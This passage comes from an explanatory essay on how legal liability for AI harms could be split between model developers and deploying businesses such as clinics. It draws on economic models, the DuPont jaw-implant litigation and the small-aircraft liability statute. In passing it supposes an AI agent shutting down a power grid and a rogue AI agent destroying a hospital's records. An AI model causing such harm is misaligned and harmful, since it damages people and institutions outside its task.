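Competition has the opposite effect on deployers. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so deployers in the model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

These results assume that the deployers are alike, that AI does not drive any of them out of business, and that more safety data reduces accidents in a predictable way. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic harm, so the model suits frequent errors such as wrong doses much better than an AI agent shutting down a power grid, where the damage could exceed everything the firms own.

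### Moving liability or adding to it

Suppose a clinic expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages over its chatbot, and a new law makes the developer pay $60,000 of that. The developer can raise the clinic's fee by $60,000, so both bear the same total cost as before. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that splitting existing liability this way changes only the fees and leaves safety work and profits the same.

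Tsoy gets this result by letting the developer and the deployer negotiate the deployer's safety work along with the fee, because a liable developer wants its customers to take some minimum care. In practice, a developer may struggle to check whether a clinic tested its leaflets with the chatbot. If it can't check, moving liability to the developer could weaken the clinic's reason to be careful.

Adding new liability has two opposing effects. Firms have more accident costs to avoid, so they have more reason to invest in safety. But the business also becomes less profitable, so they gain less from each improvement. In the model, the incentive is proportional to

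(1 − a − w) × b

where 1 is the highest price that any customer would pay and *w* is the cost of running the model. Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and *b* is 0.02, which gives 0.010. New liability that adds 0.01 of avoidable cost and 0.05 of unavoidable cost changes this to 0.45 × 0.03, or 0.0135, so safety work increases. If the unavoidable part is 0.20 instead, the result is 0.30 × 0.03, or 0.009, and safety work falls. Legal fees for defending weak claims are a good example of a cost that better safety training may do little to reduce.

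### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards instead of damages. Their model is still relevant to liability, because a negligence standard also sets how much care is enough for a firm.

In the simplest version of the model, a developer and one deployer first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each extra step of safety costs more than the last. The table applies the model's equations to a developer and a clinic that split the revenue equally and have the same costs.

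| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Clinic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Clinic must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Clinic must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and clinic 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

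With no rule, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Requiring the clinic to reach only 0.40 makes the product less safe, because it lets the developer stop working on safety. The clinic must then reach 0.40 by itself or leave the market, and it still makes a small profit by complying. The developer loses some revenue because the product is less safe, but it saves more by doing no safety work.

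In this example, this happens only when the standard is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower standard changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping. A standard of 0.50 or more cannot make the product less safe than it was without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard for deployers alone will lower safety whenever the two firms share the revenue. The effect is larger when the developer takes a bigger share.

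Standards for both firms can leave everyone better off, as the last row shows. Each firm would gain if both did more safety work, but without a legal requirement, neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do it.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards for either developers or deployers never reduce total safety work. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their model, which simplifies costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain also matters. In Tsoy's model, a developer that cuts its safety work has a worse product to sell when it negotiates the fee, so it loses part of what it saved. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer secures its share before it chooses how much safety work to do.

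Tsoy's version better describes a developer that finishes a model and then sets a price for access, and the other version one with a long revenue-sharing contract. A legislature should worry more about a weak deployer-only standard in markets where such contracts are common.

### DuPont and the jaw implants

Medical implants offer the best available evidence on what happens when liability reaches a supplier of general-purpose material. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants.

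DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants also faced many lawsuits.

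In January 1993, DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales of its materials for permanent implants within about a year, according to a letter reprinted in the appendix to Galasso and Luo's study. Makers of temporary implants could still buy the materials, but only under contracts that managed DuPont's risk. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required buyers to indemnify them, meaning to cover their losses, and to prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

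In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) find that suppliers' increased liability risk had a large negative effect on new medical implants. They compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the result would not simply reflect the products that had failed. In the 2019 version of the study, they estimate that implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to patents for other devices after 1990. The two groups had followed similar trends before then, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

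Implant makers might also have cut back because they feared lawsuits against themselves, or because patients no longer wanted implants. Two findings suggest that supply was an important cause. Patents by American firms fell more than those by foreign firms, which sold in the same market but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Hospital data also showed no significant fall in the number of implant operations.

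Patents on the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. Implants were such a small part of the suppliers' business that it made more sense for them to stop selling polymers for implants than to change their research.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that supply raw materials for implants, as long as they do not help to design, test or make the implants and the material itself is not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss a case early and so avoid years of legal costs. Implant patenting recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better indemnities. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level to make up the shortfall, so the missing patents appear to have been lost rather than delayed.

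Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but their study measures innovation rather than injuries, so this figure does not fully count the benefit of fewer failures. Liability also does not always discourage research. They cite earlier work that found more research spending at companies with higher liability insurance costs. Their later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), finds that lawsuits led to fewer new products in the affected category but seemed to make firms develop safer ones.

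Like DuPont, AI developers sell one general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, many of them too small to pay a large judgment. But a medical chatbot depends on its model much more than a jaw implant depends on one brand of polymer. The model writes the answer that injures the girl, and better training might have prevented it, whereas DuPont could have done little to its polymer to avoid these lawsuits. Withdrawing from health care may also cost an AI developer more than it cost DuPont, if health care is a large part of the developer's business.

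The 1998 Act is a narrow precedent for protecting AI developers from liability. A similar law would still leave a developer liable if its model was defective or if the developer had helped the clinic design the chatbot. The RISE Act, by contrast, would protect developers from suits over the model's own errors.

### Small aircraft after 18 years

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against manufacturers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Annual sales of these aircraft had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000, and manufacturers were still defending suits over planes they had built decades earlier.

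The Act phases liability out rather than in, because a manufacturer's liability for each plane ends when the plane reaches a fixed age. The Future of Life Institute's proposed five-year liability tail for open-weight models would work similarly.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, use the 18-year limit to study how owners and pilots respond when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. Normally, a change in liability affects both the product and the way people use it, so the two effects are hard to separate. Here the manufacturer had already built the planes and no longer controlled them, so any quick change in their accident rate had to come mostly from the people who owned and flew them.

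Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that the end of aircraft manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. The fall came largely from modest changes in how much and what kind of flying people did. Some of the safety gain therefore came from flights that people no longer took, which is also a loss.

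The result is a reason not to make developers pay all damages. If a clinic knows that only the developer will owe damages, it may check the chatbot's answers less carefully. But pilots had an unusually strong reason to take more care because they were on the plane, whereas a clinic's managers do not take the medicine its chatbot recommends.

The study also doesn't show how manufacturers would design new planes if they had no liability from the start. That gap matters a lot for a hosted model, which the developer can still correct after release. An old open-weight model is much more like an 18-year-old plane. Its developer can't repair the copies that clinics run, but the clinics can test or replace them.

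Congress limited the exemption. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people who were not aboard the aircraft and passengers on medical flights can still sue. These people usually cannot inspect the plane or choose a safer one, much as the girl cannot inspect the clinic's model. AVweb also notes that the Act shifted liability risk to pilots, mechanics, owners and parts makers.

### What a liable developer might do

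The simplest response is to raise prices. Galasso and Luo model a supplier whose customers value its product differently. Suppose access to an AI model is worth anything from nothing to $1,000 a year to different clinics, after their own costs. With no liability, the developer earns most by charging $500, and half the clinics buy. If each clinic adds $200 in expected liability, the best price is $600, and 40 per cent buy. Once the expected liability passes $1,000, no price is profitable and the developer leaves the market.

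If a supplier raises its price equally for everyone, careful clinics pay for the mistakes of careless ones. DuPont could not easily charge implant makers more, because they could buy the same polymer from a wholesaler. A developer that hosts its model can charge medical customers more and offer a discount to those that test their chatbots. Such a developer should therefore be less likely than the implant suppliers were to stop serving medical customers entirely.

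A liable developer can also limit what its customers do. Williams and colleagues warn that rules making developers responsible for later modifications could lead them to restrict modifications too much. For example, a developer might stop anyone from training its model further on medical texts, even though some of that training would make the model's answers about children's doses more accurate. Or it might ban medical uses in its terms of service, leaving clinics to find another supplier.

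Monitoring is a better response when the developer can see how customers use the model. The developer could test the clinic's chatbot with questions about children and suspend access if the answers were dangerous. But under a notice-based duty, looking for problems would also increase the developer's liability. A developer of an open-weight model has few of these options after release, so it may charge for a hosted version or decide not to publish the weights.

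If the clinic agreed to cover the developer's liability losses, the developer could keep selling the model unchanged. This works best for large customers. Patents fell least at the six largest device companies, which could more easily offer suppliers contracts and insurance. A hospital chain could likewise indemnify a developer, but a small clinic might lose access to the model because developers wouldn't trust its promise to pay.

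The developer can instead promise to cover the clinic. That gives the developer a reason to improve the model, but it may weaken the clinic's reason to write careful instructions. A sensible contract would make each firm pay for the faults it controls, though they might disagree about whether a wrong dose came from the model or the leaflets.

### Strangers and firms that cannot pay

If firms could negotiate at no cost and always pay what they owed, it would matter little which of them the law held liable. They would agree that whichever firm could prevent an accident most cheaply should do so, and adjust the price to match.

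This works only if the law makes the developer or the clinic pay for the whole harm. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent $3 million of harm to patients. The patients take no part in the firms' negotiations, so if neither firm owes them anything, the firms save $1 million by skipping the test, however well they negotiate.

Patients might avoid a clinic with a bad reputation, which would give it some reason to pay for the test. Strangers can't put this pressure on a firm. If a rogue AI agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer or with the business that was using the agent. Neither firm loses the hospital as a customer, so without liability the hospital's losses barely affect their decisions.

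Contracts also fail when a firm cannot pay. Suppose a clinic has $500,000 in assets and insurance, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that its chatbot will cause a $3 million injury. An annual safety check costing $20,000 would prevent the injury. The expected harm is $30,000 a year, so the check is worth buying. But the clinic can lose only $500,000, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, and it skips the check.

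If the developer must pay whatever the clinic cannot, the developer's expected bill is $25,000 a year. It would do better to pay for the check, or to supply only clinics that do the check. An indemnity from the clinic would not protect the developer, because the clinic has nothing left after paying the first $500,000.

This limits Tsoy's finding that splitting liability changes only the fees. Making the developer jointly liable splits the first $500,000 between the two firms, but it also adds $2.5 million that neither would otherwise have paid.

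There is still an argument for leaving liability with the customer. Galasso and Luo cite theoretical work by Hay and Spier on manufacturers whose customers might injure other people and be unable to pay. Making the manufacturer liable for the damages a customer cannot pay can be best. But leaving all the liability with customers may be better if they differ widely and know more about their own risks than the manufacturer does. A developer that cannot tell careful clinics from careless ones would have to charge them all the same price or refuse them all. Compulsory insurance for clinics could help, because an insurer can inspect each one and set its premium accordingly.

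Developers may be unable to pay too. A start-up with $10 million can lose no more than that, so liability gives it little more reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $10 million one. Making deployers liable as well would not fix this if they have even less money. For harms of that size, the law would need compulsory insurance, a shared pool like the one for nuclear power, or regulation that applies before release.

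### Who should become liable first?

Negligence law probably already applies to both developers and deployers, so a legislature can put one of them first only by adding to that firm's liability or shielding the other. The models do not cover one firm becoming liable before the other. The implant and aircraft studies each cover a change in liability for one kind of firm, so the comparison below is an inference from them.

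| Response | Deployers first | Developers first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety work | Rises only if deployers pay for it; may fall if their standard is weak | Likely to rise at once | Likely to rise at once |
| Clinic's care | Rises, but only up to what it can pay | May fall unless the developer requires it | Rises, and the developer has reason to check it |
| Price | The clinic may charge patients more | The developer charges clinics more | Both may charge more |
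| Access limits and withdrawal | Some clinics stop using AI for risky tasks | The developer may restrict or end medical use | Both are possible, but careful clinics reduce the developer's risk |
| Monitoring | Mostly by the clinic | Mostly by the developer | By both |
| Indemnities | Clinics ask developers for them | Developers ask clinics for them | Firms divide the cost by contract |
| Injury the clinic cannot pay for | The victim bears the rest | The developer pays | The developer pays what the clinic cannot |

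Making deployers liable first has some appeal, because they know their customers and choose how to use the model, and because it avoids a sudden withdrawal by developers. But in the fever-medicine example, the first firm to become liable would be the one that knows least about the model and is least able to pay for the girl's care. A developer that expected to become liable within the life of its current model would have some reason to prepare, as in the earlier four-year example.

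The second date could then be disruptive. Suppose clinics become liable in 2028 and developers in 2031. By then, several small clinics may have gone bankrupt after large judgments. Developers would see that they were about to face claims their customers could not pay, as happened to DuPont after Vitek failed, and might stop supplying small clinics.

Making developers liable first makes the later start of clinics' liability less abrupt. Developers would probably demand indemnities, insurance and testing from clinics straight away, so many clinics would face some of the cost before the law made them liable. But developers might also withdraw from useful medical services during the first stage. And if a developer cannot monitor its customers, clinics may take less care until their own liability begins.

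Making the developer and the clinic liable from the same date avoids most of these problems. Each has a reason to use what it knows, and the developer still has to pay if the clinic cannot. Developers might still withdraw, however. To reduce that risk, a legislature could offer quick dismissal to developers whose models plainly did not contribute to the injury, which would reduce the kind of legal costs that led DuPont to withdraw. It could also require developers to give customers several months' notice before ending a medical service. DuPont's customers had about a year's notice, and many device makers used it to stockpile material.

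Older open-weight models are the main exception, because extra liability for the developer will not make existing copies safer. Deployers can stop using those copies, so it makes sense for a new law to apply to deployers first. The developer's liability for its next release could begin on the same day as the deployers' liability.
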